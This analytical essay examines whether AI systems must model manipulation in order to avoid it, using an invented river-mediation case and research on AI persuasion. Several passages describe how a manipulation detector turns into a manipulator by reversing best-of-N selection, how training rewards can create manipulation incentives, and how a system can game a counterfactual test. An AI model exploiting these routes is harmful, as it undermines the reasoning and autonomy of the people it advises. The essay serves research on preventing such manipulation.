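# Whether avoiding manipulation requires an AI to model manipulation

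## Manipulation, persuasion and what counts as avoiding manipulation

Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or impairing a person's reasoning. Most people distinguish it from honest persuasion and think it is usually wrong. The distinction now matters in practice to AI developers, because a system that advises people or mediates between them has to influence them to do its job. One argument holds that such a system can reliably avoid manipulating people only if it can represent which influences would be manipulative. If so, avoiding manipulation requires much the same abilities as persuading people, and developers cannot prevent manipulation reliably by leaving those abilities out. Critics think other methods could work, such as keeping the system ignorant of human psychology or binding it with fixed rules.

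In an invented case, two towns share a river. The upper town uses it to irrigate orchards and the lower town uses it for drinking water, but in dry summers there isn't enough for both. They agree to let an AI system mediate, talking to each council in private and to both together. It has to explain what the flow measurements mean, reframe demands (a claim to "our water" might become a request for a guaranteed minimum in August) and propose terms. All of this changes what council members believe or want.

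Even the choice of words can influence a decision. The mediator can describe the same deal as letting the upper town keep 70 percent of the water it now draws, or as taking 30 percent away. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) cites evidence that patients choose an operation more often when told of a 90 percent survival rate than when told of a 10 percent fatality rate. A doctor has to use one of the figures, or at least put one first. The entry rejects the argument, made by some defenders of "nudges" (small changes to how a choice is presented), that deliberate framing cannot be manipulative because some framing is unavoidable. It argues that a passenger on a packed subway car will inevitably bump into people, but this doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the door.

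### Neighbouring terms

Influence is any effect that one party's words or acts have on another's beliefs, feelings, wants or choices. Persuasion is influence aimed at changing a belief or a choice, and rational persuasion uses reasons and evidence the listener can weigh.

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) describes coercion as constraining someone's options until the only rational course left is the one the coercer intends. A mediator that threatened to have the lower town's supply shut off would be coercing the town's council without impairing its reasoning.

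To deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to believe something you think is false. Susser and his co-authors treat deception as a special case of manipulation, as do Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*. Carroll, Chan and colleagues also point out that true statements can manipulate. For example, someone who wants to keep you off a plane can tell you about real crashes that happened recently.

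### Four accounts and their hard cases

Philosophers disagree about what makes an influence manipulative, even in ordinary cases. Suppose the lower town's chief negotiator lived through a summer when the taps ran dry. The mediator begins a private session by showing her a photograph of the empty riverbed from that year. The photograph is genuine, and she has seen it before. Within the hour, she accepts terms she had rejected the previous week.

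One common idea is that manipulation bypasses rational deliberation. Read strictly, this covers hypnosis and subliminal advertising, as popularly imagined, and very little else. Guilt trips, nagging and exaggeration all influence people while they are deliberating, so the strict reading leaves out most of what people call manipulation. A looser reading counts any non-rational influence, but this would include graphic anti-smoking images, which may give smokers no new information and work on their feelings, yet do not seem manipulative. One could widen "rational" to include fitting emotions, but then one needs to say which emotional appeals are fitting, which is close to the original question. Several recent authors therefore describe manipulation as damage to reasoning. For Massimo Renzo, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, the manipulator uses the target's reasoning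 and interferes with her efforts to respond to the reasons she has. This fits ordinary cases better, though it leaves open whether the reasons that matter are those she would recognise or those she in fact has.

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting her vulnerabilities as a decision-maker. An influence is covert if she is not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it by trying to understand what was affecting her. Showing the photograph would not be covert, and so would not be manipulation, if the mediator said, "I am showing you this because I think you are underrating the risk of another dry year."

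The hard case is manipulation that isn't hidden. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, borrows an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York. Her father thinks the city is too dangerous and spends a weekend telling her how sick with fear her parents will be, knowing that this will make her feel extremely guilty. She cancels. Her father need not hide anything about the tactic. Susser and his co-authors reply to such examples that the manipulator was probably trying to conceal the strategy and failing, and that once people know about an influence, they can take it into account when deciding. This reply fits Janice's case poorly, because she may feel just as guilty even if she sees exactly what her father is doing.

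Klenk also objects that defining manipulation as hidden influence makes it depend on what the target notices rather than on what the manipulator does. If a car buyer notices that the salesman is playing on his pride, the definition implies that no manipulation took place, even though the salesman did just what he would have done to a less alert customer. This objection seems weaker. Susser and colleagues do say that manipulation succeeds only when the target is unaware, but they also call the attempt at covertness central, so they can say that the salesman tried to manipulate the buyer and failed. The two towns would presumably want a mediator that does not try to manipulate them.

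A third group of accounts treats manipulation as trickery. Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that there are norms for beliefs, desires and emotions, and that manipulative action is the attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it does not suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something of little relevance to the choice. On this view, whether the photograph is manipulative depends on how likely another dry year is. If one is likely, the negotiator's fear suits the situation, and the mediator has helped her to see her position. If the new reservoir has made a repeat almost impossible, she has been tricked into a fear she should not have.

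Supporters of this view disagree about whose standard applies. Suppose the mediator's forecasts are wrong and it believes the danger is real. The fear it induces is then sound by the mediator's standard but faulty by an objective one.

Pressure is the hard case for the view that manipulation is trickery. A teenager who nags for a phone doesn't create a false belief, and the parent who gives in knows what has happened. Noggle's more recent answer, from 2025, is that pressure also works by inducing a mistake, because it gets people to act against their own better judgement. Whether nagging and emotional blackmail work that way is still disputed.

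On Klenk's own proposal, someone acts manipulatively if and only if they aim to get another person to do, think or feel something by some method, and disregard whether that method reveals to the person any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it. So it matters why the mediator picked the photograph. Perhaps it did so because the picture shows what an August without reserves is like. Or perhaps it had found that this negotiator signs things after seeing the riverbed, and would have used the picture even if it had revealed nothing. Only the second is manipulative, though the two sessions might be identical word for word.

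In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk (2024) applies this account to a case borrowed from Moti Gorin, in which a politician gives voters sound arguments only because she thinks they are the most effective way to win. Klenk thinks she is still manipulating the voters. Many readers will hesitate to agree, since the voters have received exactly what a sincere candidate would have given them. The account also counts much ordinary selling as manipulation. Klenk accepts this and keeps the word morally neutral, so a parent who manages a small child without explaining may be manipulating the child and doing nothing wrong. "Avoid manipulation" is then no longer an obviously good instruction. Klenk (2024) also concedes that the account risks classing too much of what generative AI does as manipulative.

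None of the four has won general agreement. Shlomo Cohen argued in 2025 that manipulation has no set of necessary and sufficient conditions, only greater or lesser resemblance to clear examples. Others combine the candidate features into a list. Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* (2024), a post in a series by Klenk, objects that a list does not explain what its items have in common and can give a designer conflicting instructions, as when being transparent with someone would also harm them. For the river mediator, the views agree on the clearest cases. Lying about the flow data is manipulative on almost any view (on Klenk's, provided the mediator does not care whether the lie reveals reasons), and no view treats presenting the data because they bear on the choice as manipulation. The disagreement is about the many tactics in between. If its builders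 tested the mediator only for hidden tactics, it could pass while openly playing on the negotiator's guilt.

### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues focus on AI systems, particularly those that manipulate without their designers intending it. They describe four axes along which definitions of manipulation vary, and the difficulty of measuring each, rather than proposing another definition.

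A system has an incentive to influence people in some way if doing so raises its reward in training. More formally, a causal diagram contains a path from the system's actions to its reward that runs through a person's mental state. Suppose the mediator's developers reward it for signed agreements. One path to the reward runs through the negotiators' understanding of the river and another through their fear of drought, and the reward does not distinguish between them. An incentive is not sufficient for manipulation, because the system may never learn to exploit it. It is not necessary either, because a system with random settings could manipulate people by chance.

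On their definition, a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. This doesn't require an inner life. The definition is meant to separate systems that reliably act on their incentives from those that manipulate by accident. There is no agreed way to measure intent, partly because the relevant plans and expectations may be inside a language model, where they are hard to read.

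Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her. Carroll and colleagues think it is probably required for manipulation. They call influence persuasion if the person knows about it and assents, and coercion if she knows about it and does not assent. Janice's case again fits these categories poorly. She knows about her father's influence and does not welcome it, but the definition of coercion they cite involves reducing a person's acceptable options to one. Her father has not done that, since she could still get on the plane.

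To say that the mediator harmed the lower town's council by changing its views, one has to compare those views with a baseline of what they would otherwise have been. Without the mediator, the councils might have spent another decade quarrelling. Choosing the baseline is partly a value judgement, which some authors have tried to avoid by counting all intentional influence as manipulative. Carroll and colleagues respond with the example of a tutoring system that chooses the order of mathematics exercises. The system is meant to change what students believe and would be useless if it didn't, and the same is true of a mediator.

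A further question is whether a machine without humanlike intentions can manipulate at all. The Cardiff post describes automated A/B testing, in which software shows two versions of a web page to different visitors and then adopts whichever sells more. A designer who wanted only a "good" page can end up with one that exploits its visitors without anyone intending it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the possible responses. One can drop the requirement of intent, or keep it and deny that the page manipulates anyone, though many will find both unappealing. Jessica Pepp and her co-authors proposed in 2022 that technologies manipulate in a looser sense than people do. Another option is to trace the manipulation back to a designer who took too little care. Klenk's 2024 essay defines manipulation by function instead of aim. On this account, an influence is manipulative if it serves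 to produce some effect and its form is not explained by the purpose of revealing reasons. The looser sense is enough for the question of avoidance, because a process with no intentions can still select the messages that best exploit the negotiator's fear and leave her town with the same bad treaty.

### Three grades of avoidance

A stone doesn't manipulate anyone, and perhaps neither does a mediator that has dealt only with calm hydraulic engineers and has never met anyone it could easily exploit. Both merely happen not to manipulate, which should give little reassurance to a town choosing a mediator.

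Reliable avoidance is a stricter standard, which a system meets if it does not manipulate across varied and new situations, stays useful while doing so, and does not owe its record to luck. The stone never manipulates, but it fails this standard because it is not useful. A mediator that answered every question by reading out flow data would fail for the same reason. The mediator that has met only engineers fails because its record may be due to luck, at least until someone has watched it deal with a frightened negotiator.

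A system might also refrain from an act because it would be manipulative. Such a mediator considers the riverbed photograph, works out that it would sway the negotiator mainly by reviving a panic out of proportion to the present danger, and decides not to use it for that reason. Its record could look the same as that of a mediator whose rules forbid photographs, or one that knows nothing about her past. It would act differently from the rule-following mediator in cases the rules did not foresee, such as a sound recording or an accurate statistic placed where it would frighten her most.

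The dispute is about whether a system can reliably avoid manipulation if it cannot tell which acts would manipulate, and so could never refrain from an act for that reason. Nobody disputes that a system can happen not to manipulate.

### Competence, disposition and how persuasive AI now is

The mediator might not manipulate the negotiator because it can't, or because it can but doesn't. Competence is what a system can do when it tries or is directed to. Disposition is what it tends to do across circumstances, given what it can do, and researchers who evaluate AI models often call this "propensity". To test the mediator's competence, one could order it to get the negotiator's signature by any means and study what it writes. To learn its disposition, one would have to watch many ordinary sessions, including some in which manipulation would help it succeed. A measured rate of manipulative behaviour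 is hard to interpret without knowing whether the test measured competence or disposition.

The difference affects what we can conclude from a system's record of not manipulating people. Carroll and colleagues note that a system may not exploit an incentive to manipulate because it has had too little data or training, or lacks the capacity. A mediator that was harmless for those reasons might become harmful after its next upgrade.

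It is no longer safe to assume that AI models can't persuade people, at least in text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a human persuader, and rated it again. Conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. The AI models moved opinion 8.2 points further than randomly recruited laypeople did, 5.6 points further than the best performers from a four-round persuasion tournament, and 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. In a later experiment, an AI model asked people to give part of a £1 bonus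 to Save the Children and raised donations by 21 pence per person compared with a control conversation. Professional canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity increased them by about 7 pence.

When the researchers followed up with participants five to ten months later, the AI models' effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect of the human persuaders. The participants were also paid volunteers talking with strangers, so the results may not carry over to a council that has known its negotiators for years.

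Most of the advantage seems to come from how much information the models gave. They made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When the researchers held a model to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 and did no better than coached debaters. The researchers had told the models to rely on information because earlier work had found it the most effective strategy. So although rational persuasion is supposed to involve giving people facts, the models were close to Gorin's politician. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants who had heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied (the correlation was 0.05). Skill at persuading doesn't prove skill at manipulating, but a persuader in these conversations would have lost little by making things up.

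## What it means for an AI system to model manipulation

Those who think a mediator needs a model of manipulation mean an internal representation that lets it tell manipulative influences from others. The word "model" can refer to at least five abilities: predicting how someone will respond, recognising a manipulative message, composing one, using the concept of manipulation when deciding what to do, and noticing manipulation in one's own drafts. A system can have some of these abilities without the others. For example, it can be very persuasive and still be unable to tell which of its messages manipulate people.

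### Predicting, recognising and composing

The river mediator may be able to predict that the lower town's negotiator will accept a deal if she hears the drought forecast first, and will walk out if she hears the price first. This requires a human model, meaning a representation of how people think, feel and respond, but no concept of manipulation. Recognition is a separate skill that would let the mediator read a transcript of the session with the riverbed photograph and pick out the photograph as suspect. Production is the ability to compose an effective manipulative message, which here means thinking of the photograph and choosing when to show it.

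In practice, methods for recognizing manipulation can be poor at predicting how much it changes people's beliefs. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, had 1,035 people discuss everyday questions, such as whether to start investing, with OpenAI's GPT-4o. In some conditions, they gave the model a hidden incentive, such as promoting risky investments, and instructed it to use manipulative tactics. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers then scored the transcripts with nine measures from earlier work on detecting manipulation and judging persuasion. Eight had no significant correlation with how far people's beliefs moved, and the ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of only 0.14.

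Four language models did better when the researchers asked them to predict each person's final rating directly. Their predicted changes still correlated only weakly with the real ones, at between 0.38 and 0.46. The best model's typical error was about 20 points, and the changes had a standard deviation of about 22, so it did only slightly better than if it had guessed the average change every time. Telling the models about people's demographics and personality made no consistent difference. A mediator might therefore recognise the photograph as a manipulative tactic but have little idea whether it would work on this negotiator.

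Persuading someone may not require much understanding of them either. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which a persuader must get a target to choose one of three policy proposals by revealing some facts and withholding others. The first target was a bot that responded only to relevant facts. When persuaders had to find out for themselves what the bot knew and valued, OpenAI's o3 model won 6 percent of games and human persuaders won 29 percent. When they were shown this information, o3 won 65 percent and humans 22 percent. When people replaced the bot, o3 won 51 percent of the games in which it could not see what they knew and valued, at least matching the human persuaders' 34 percent. Rhetoric can sway people, and people often volunteer what they want, so o3 could succeed without first working out what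 they were thinking.

o3 dates from April 2025, and later models plan better around other people's beliefs. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, asked models to give simulated characters particular beliefs by moving objects and sending characters from room to room. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80 percent of tasks and did better than the human participants. The characters had no hidden values to discover, so this doesn't show that the weakness Moore and colleagues found has gone. All the models, like the humans, were better at inducing true beliefs than false ones. To induce a false belief, one also has to control what the character doesn't see. If the same is true of conversation, deceiving people is harder than informing them, but a more capable model could presumably learn to do both.

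### Using the concept, and checking one's own drafts

A mediator might answer correctly when asked whether showing the riverbed photograph would be manipulative, and then show it an hour later. It has the concept of manipulation but doesn't use it to choose messages. Questions about manipulation alone would not reveal this. A tester would have to change the mediator's verdict on the photograph, for example by telling it that the new reservoir has made another dry summer almost impossible, and see whether its behaviour changed too.

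An AI system might also recognise manipulation in other people's messages but miss it in its own. The nearest evidence is about reasoning mistakes. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) put the same mistake (such as 1 + 1 = 3) either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer, and measured how often the model still reached the right result. Across 14 open models without special training in reasoning, the success rate averaged 64.5 percent lower in relative terms when the mistake was in the model's own answer. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake closed most of the gap, so the models were able to correct themselves but were not doing so.

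The blind spot seems to explain fewer of the mistakes that models make unprompted. When Tsui presented models' own uncorrected errors to them as if a user had made them, the models caught only about 4 to 11 percent. Manipulation may also behave differently from arithmetic, since a persuasive paragraph has no correct answer to check it against. But the method would be easy to adapt. The mediator's builders could show it one of its own drafts twice, once labeled as its own and once as a letter from the upper town's lawyer, and compare its verdicts.

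### Where the representation sits

So far the model of manipulation has been inside the mediator, the system that speaks to the councils. If the model has to be there, the main questions are whether the mediator can learn enough to recognise manipulation without getting better at it, and whether it will use that knowledge to avoid manipulating.

The model of manipulation could instead sit in a separate filter that reads each draft before the negotiator sees it. The mediator itself may then have no model of manipulation, in which case whether "the AI" models manipulation depends on whether the filter counts as part of it. The important questions are whether the filter can keep up with a mediator that finds new tactics, and who can remove the filter. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) takes a related approach, presenting an interface that exposes manipulative tactics in a language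 model's output and leaves the decision to the reader.

A third possibility is that only the designers understand manipulation. They might forbid photographs and any mention of past droughts, and the mediator could follow these rules without knowing what they are for. Carroll and colleagues describe a less obvious version, in which designers optimise a system using a deliberately inaccurate causal model. In that model, the system's outputs have no effect on certain parts of the user's state, such as her mood, so the optimisation ignores any benefit from changing them. Someone still has to decide which parts to protect. Avoiding manipulation then depends on whether the designers foresaw enough, because their understanding affects the mediator only through choices they made before it met the negotiator.

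People who say that an AI can avoid manipulation without modelling it may therefore mean only that someone or something else does the modelling. That would still refute the claim that the speaking system needs the model, but it would not show that avoiding manipulation requires no model at all.

### Whether recognition gives production

A system that can recognise manipulation is not necessarily good at producing it. Language models are generally better at checking outputs than at producing them, a pattern that *The Future of Facts* (2026) discusses as the "generation-verification gap". This is probably partly because a check can come down to a single word, true or false, while an answer is a long sequence of words, any of which can go wrong. Reading and writing also differ somewhat within a single network. *Production and Perception in LLMs* (2026) compared the probabilities that five open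 models assigned to the same text when the prompt asked them to write it and when the prompt framed them as reading it. The probabilities differed more between these two conditions than between two differently worded requests to write.

However, this gap offers little protection, because anyone can combine a system that recognises manipulation with one that writes varied drafts. Suppose the mediator writes 100 independent drafts of its next message, and a detector scores how manipulative each would be for this negotiator. If the scores are normally distributed, the lowest will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations below the mean. A mediator that sends the lowest-scoring draft is using the detector as a filter.

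The normal distribution is symmetric, so the highest score will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. Reversing one sign in the code makes the program keep the highest-scoring draft instead of the lowest, which turns the filter into a manipulator without any further training. Even with only 12 drafts, the highest score is on average about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, and with 1,000 it is about 3.2.

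Researchers have already used selection in this way to make models more persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) trained a model on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's political opinion. At every turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the program sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This made open models 2.3 percentage points more persuasive on average. One small model's persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching or exceeding that of a version of GPT-4o. Training models instead to imitate the 9,000 most persuasive earlier dialogues produced no significant gain. However, the prediction model was trained to predict persuasion rather than manipulation, and much of what it selected may have been honest.

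Selection also fails if all 100 of the mediator's drafts are plain summaries of the flow data, because the most manipulative of them is still a plain summary. Hackenburg and colleagues found a smaller gain, about 0.6 points, when they applied selection to leading commercial models, and suggest that those models' replies may have been too similar for selection to make much difference. The filter may choose a draft that is the least manipulative but also the least useful, so the mediator needs a separate measure of whether a message helps.

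The detector also has to stay accurate at the extremes. The draft with the highest score is likely to be manipulative, but the detector is also likely to have overrated it. Suppose that scores correlate at 0.5 with how manipulative the drafts really are, and that both are normally distributed. A draft that scores 2.5 standard deviations above the mean will then on average be only 1.25 above it in actual manipulativeness, and filtering by score will reduce manipulation by only half as much as the scores suggest. The gap could be larger if the detector was trained on few extreme examples or if the drafts come from a system trained to evade it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes that researchers disagree about what counts as manipulation, so whoever labels the detector's training examples has to choose a definition.

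Finally, a message that scores as manipulative does not necessarily influence people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the US and India, and found that how often the model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict whether it changed people's beliefs or behaviour. This fits what Shen and colleagues found with the earlier detectors.

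This last limit is a much bigger problem for a manipulator than for a filter. A filter only has to remove manipulative messages, whether or not they would have worked. Someone who reverses the filter to produce manipulation wants messages that work, but may get only ones that look like textbook manipulation. A predictor of opinion change, such as the one Hackenburg and colleagues trained, is more useful to a manipulator but makes a poor filter, because a mediator that always sent the draft that would move the negotiator least would throw out good arguments along with bad ones. The sign-reversal worry is therefore most serious for a detector that both recognises manipulation and predicts its effect on a particular listener. Whether a good filter has to do both depends partly on the definition of manipulation. On Noggle's account, for example, it would have to predict whether the photograph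 would leave this negotiator with a fear that doesn't suit her situation.

### A test based on counterfactual preferences

A detector needs a criterion for manipulation, and Stuart Armstrong proposes one in *Knowledge, manipulation, and free will*. He considers Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 decided not to pass on a warning of an American missile attack. Suppose Petrov would have decided differently after eggs than after porridge, and an AI butler knows this. The butler influences him whichever breakfast it serves, just as the doctor influences a patient by quoting either a survival rate or a fatality rate, so the criterion can't be influence alone.

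A commenter on the post suggested looking at what people would have done if they had wanted something else. Suppose you ask an AI to help you choose a pair of shoes. If you would end up with the blue pair whatever you had wanted, the AI is probably manipulating you. If it is helping, you learn more about the shoes and your choice still depends on your preferences.

More formally, let *v* be what the negotiator wanted before the session, *m* the way the mediator conducts it, and *c*(*v*, *m*) what the negotiator then chooses. On this test, *m* is manipulative if *c*(*v*, *m*) is the same for every *v* in some wide range. A graded version would measure how much her choice still reveals about what she originally wanted.

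To apply the test, the mediator has to imagine several versions of the negotiator and predict what each would do after seeing the photograph. One mainly wants guaranteed water in August, another wants compensation, and a third wants to keep the right to sue. The mediator needs a detailed model of human behavior for this, but no list of forbidden tactics and no notion of guilt or covertness. Its predictions would be hard to check, because only one of these negotiators exists. If current models are only slightly better than guesswork at predicting how far real people's beliefs will move, their predictions about imaginary people deserve even less trust.

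The test sometimes classifies honest statements as manipulation. Another commenter gave the example of a shop assistant who says, perhaps truthfully, that only blue shoes are in stock. If a court has ruled that only one treaty would be lawful and the mediator reports this, every version of the negotiator may sign that treaty. One could repair the test by asking whether her choice differs from the one she would have made if well informed. But then someone has to decide what a well-informed person would know and how she would weigh it, which brings back much of the dispute over definitions.

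The test can also miss manipulation that works through a person's own preferences. Janice cancelled her trip because she cares about her parents' feelings. If we vary how much she cares, her choice varies too, and her father passes the test. If we vary only how much she wants to see New York, she may cancel every time, and he fails. The test doesn't specify which preferences to vary. A mediator would also pass if it tricked each version of the negotiator into accepting the deal she already wanted.

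Another objection in the discussion was that people can apply the test only if they can think of the right counterfactuals, and a manipulator could interfere with that ability too. The commenter who proposed the test replied that it was a helpful way to think about manipulation and was never meant to withstand a system optimising against it. A mediator that used the test to choose among 100 drafts would be optimising against it. It might choose a draft that lets the negotiator's preferences affect the treaty's title and signing date, while she would accept the same share of the water whatever her preferences were.

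## The argument that reliable avoidance requires a model of manipulation

The idea that one ability serves both honest and dishonest speech goes back at least to Plato. In the *Hippias Minor*, the sophist Hippias claims that Homer made Achilles truthful and Odysseus wily and false, and that truthful and false men are opposites. Socrates asks him about arithmetic, a subject Hippias says he excels in. Asked for three times seven hundred, Hippias could give the right answer faster than anyone, and he could also lie about it more dependably. A man who can't multiply might try to lie and say the correct answer, 2,100, by accident, whereas Hippias would be wrong every time he meant to be. Hippias agrees that the same holds for geometry and astronomy, and Socrates concludes that the truthful man and the false man are the same.

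The argument depends on reliability, because anyone can tell the truth or a falsehood by luck, but only someone who knows the answer can do either whenever he chooses. But Plato exaggerates how hard it is to lie without knowing the answer. A man guessing at three times seven hundred will almost never say 2,100, so he can lie about it nearly as well as Hippias can. If the question were yes-or-no, half of his attempted lies would be true. He could also avoid lying by refusing to answer, just as a mediator can avoid manipulating anyone by keeping silent. But he can't reliably give people correct answers without knowing arithmetic.

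Aristotle applied a similar idea to rhetoric, which he described as the ability to find the available means of persuasion in any given case. He thought that the same ability identifies both the real means and the merely apparent ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Rhetoric* (2002) explains that these means include the speaker's character and the listener's emotions as well as argument. Aristotle thought that speakers should not persuade people to do wrong, but he wanted them to be able to argue either side of a question so that they could see how matters really stand and answer opponents who argue unfairly. He believed that a person's purpose, rather than their ability, makes them a sophist.

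He also believed that the truth is naturally easier to argue for, which would give honest speakers an advantage. The experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues give this little support, because accuracy seemed to matter less than the number of claims.

In the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle objects that the argument in Plato's *Hippias* treats anyone who is able to deceive as a false man. For Aristotle, a false man is someone who readily tells falsehoods and is fond of them for their own sake. He also rejects the dialogue's claim that people who do wrong on purpose are better than people who do it by mistake, just as a man who limps on purpose is better than one who can't help it. Aristotle answers that the man who limps on purpose is only imitating a limp. If he made himself lame on purpose, he would presumably be worse, and the same goes for moral character.

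Aristotle answers Plato's argument about competence with a point about disposition, and scholars still disagree about whether Plato confused the two. Weiss (1981), in *Ὁ ἀγαθός as ὁ δυνατός in the Hippias Minor* (the Greek means "the good man" and "the able man"), defends the argument by reading "false" throughout as "skilled at lying". Others, such as J. J. Mulhern, think Plato switches between words for what a man can do and words for what he typically does. On Weiss's reading the argument is sound, but its conclusion is only that the same people are skilled at both lying and telling the truth, which leaves open which of them will lie.

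Aristotle's description of the false man is too narrow for an AI system because it requires a fondness for falsehood. A mediator whose training rewarded signatures could learn to frighten negotiators without being fond of frightening people. It would be bad enough if the mediator tended to frighten them when doing so helped get signatures.

### The modern argument

The modern argument has four premises:

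1. A useful adviser or mediator has to influence people.
2. Whether a message manipulates depends on the listener and the setting, and not on its wording alone.
3. A system whose choices respond to this difference must carry information about it.
4. That information comes from the human model that persuasion uses.

If all four premises are true, any system that reliably avoids manipulation while staying useful already has much of what it would need to manipulate people. It refrains because of its disposition, not because it lacks the ability. The argument gives only a necessary condition for reliable avoidance, since a system could fully meet it and still use everything it knows about the negotiator to exploit her.

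The claim that a useful adviser has to influence people is almost true by definition, because influence includes any effect on someone's beliefs. But the claim is too weak to support the rest of the argument, since a tide table influences sailors without needing a model of them. The argument applies only to advisers that choose what to say partly by considering how the listener will take it. Mediators, tutors and doctors have to do this. A mediator, for example, must explain the flow measurements differently to an orchard owner and a hydrologist, and must notice when a council has misunderstood an offer. A system that only looks up facts on request may not have to consider the listener's reaction, in which case the argument does not apply to it.

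### Whether the listener and setting make the difference

Suppose the mediator is considering telling a member of the lower town's council, "Two years ago, your town came within nine days of running out of water." The remark is true and relevant to the treaty. Accounts of manipulation differ on whether it could be manipulative and on what determines this.

If manipulation has to bypass deliberation altogether, a program could usually determine from a message's form whether it is manipulative. It could block subliminal images by checking how long each one stays on the screen, without knowing who was watching. On this strict reading, the premise is mostly false. But this reading offers the two towns little protection, because it excludes almost everything they would worry about.

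The premise is much stronger if manipulation is damage to reasoning, as Renzo proposes. The same remark might help a calm councillor weigh the risk of another dry year but leave a colleague who spent those weeks queuing for bottled water unable to think about anything else in the treaty. A system with access only to the words could not tell the two cases apart.

On Susser and colleagues' account, manipulation is covert and exploits a vulnerability, and both features depend on the listener. An experienced negotiator may see at once why the mediator has brought up the nine days, while a newcomer may not. However, a fixed habit of explaining why it was making each remark would usually keep the mediator's influence from being covert, whoever was listening. The explanations would have to be true, so the mediator would need to know its own reasons. A system could be good at knowing its own reasons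 and bad at knowing its listener, or the reverse.

The setting matters especially on Noggle's account, because whether the remark induces a fitting fear depends, as with the photograph, on how likely another dry year is. The councillor's existing beliefs also matter, because someone who thinks the town had months of water left needs to hear the remark, while someone who already expects the taps to run dry every August probably doesn't. The mediator therefore has to know about rainfall and reservoirs as well as about people.

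Klenk's account fits the premise least well. It supports the claim that a message's wording doesn't settle whether it is manipulative. But on this account, the answer depends on whether the speaker chose the message to reveal reasons, which can vary even when the listener is exactly the same. A system might then avoid manipulation by trying to reveal reasons, without ever asking whether a message would manipulate. It would still need to know what would reveal reasons to this particular councillor. A table of flow rates won't reveal any to her if she can't interpret it.

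Some messages need no such analysis. Forged flow data would be manipulative in nearly any negotiation, and an announcement that lunch is at one would almost never be. The premise only has to hold for enough messages between these extremes that a mediator can't avoid them all and still be useful. This seems likely on every account except the strict one, although the accounts disagree about how much of the relevant information concerns the listener.

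### What it is worth to tell the cases apart

To see why a system needs information about the difference between informing and manipulating, suppose the remark about the nine days informs the listener in 80 percent of cases and manipulates her in the other 20 percent. If the mediator can't tell the two kinds of case apart, its choice to make the remark or leave it out can't depend on which kind it is facing.

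| What the mediator does | Cases in which it manipulates | Cases in which it withholds a useful remark |
|---|---|---|
| Always makes the remark | 20% | 0% |
| Never makes the remark | 0% | 80% |
| Makes the remark at random, 5% of the time | 1% | 76% |
| Sorts each kind of case correctly 95% of the time | 1% | 4% |

The mediator that sorts cases correctly 95 percent of the time makes a manipulative remark in 1 percent of all cases (5 percent of the 20 percent in which the remark would manipulate) and withholds a useful one in 4 percent (5 percent of the other 80 percent). A mediator that can't sort them can also get manipulation down to 1 percent, but only by staying silent 95 percent of the time, so it withholds a useful remark in 76 percent of all cases (95 percent of 80 percent). More caution makes such a mediator less manipulative but also less useful, and it can improve on both counts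 only if it has information about the cases.

Information theory gives a minimum for how much information that takes. Before the mediator learns anything about a case, its uncertainty about which kind it faces is 0.72 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. The choices of the mediator that is right 95 percent of the time carry about 0.49 bits of information about the kind of case. Processing can't add to this information, so the mediator's inputs must contain at least as much. The mediator must therefore observe something related to whether the remark would manipulate, and its choices must depend on what it observes.

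Even 95 percent accuracy falls well short of reliable avoidance in a long negotiation. If the mediator makes 40 such decisions and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it manipulates someone at least once is about 33 percent. To bring this below 1 percent, it could miss only about one manipulative case in 800. In practice, its mistakes would probably cluster on a few people whom it misreads, and it would manipulate them repeatedly while its average accuracy looked acceptable.

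A good objection is that the mediator has more than two options. Suppose it adds, "The new reservoir makes that very unlikely to happen again," and this cuts the manipulative cases from 20 percent to 2 percent without making the remark less useful. It could then say the same thing to everyone, withhold nothing, and avoid manipulation nearly as well as the mediator that sorts its cases. Careful human advisers often work this way, and it reduces how much a system has to know about each listener. But somebody still has to work out which addition would calm a frightened councillor without misleading a calm one, and notice that it would be false in a valley with no new reservoir.

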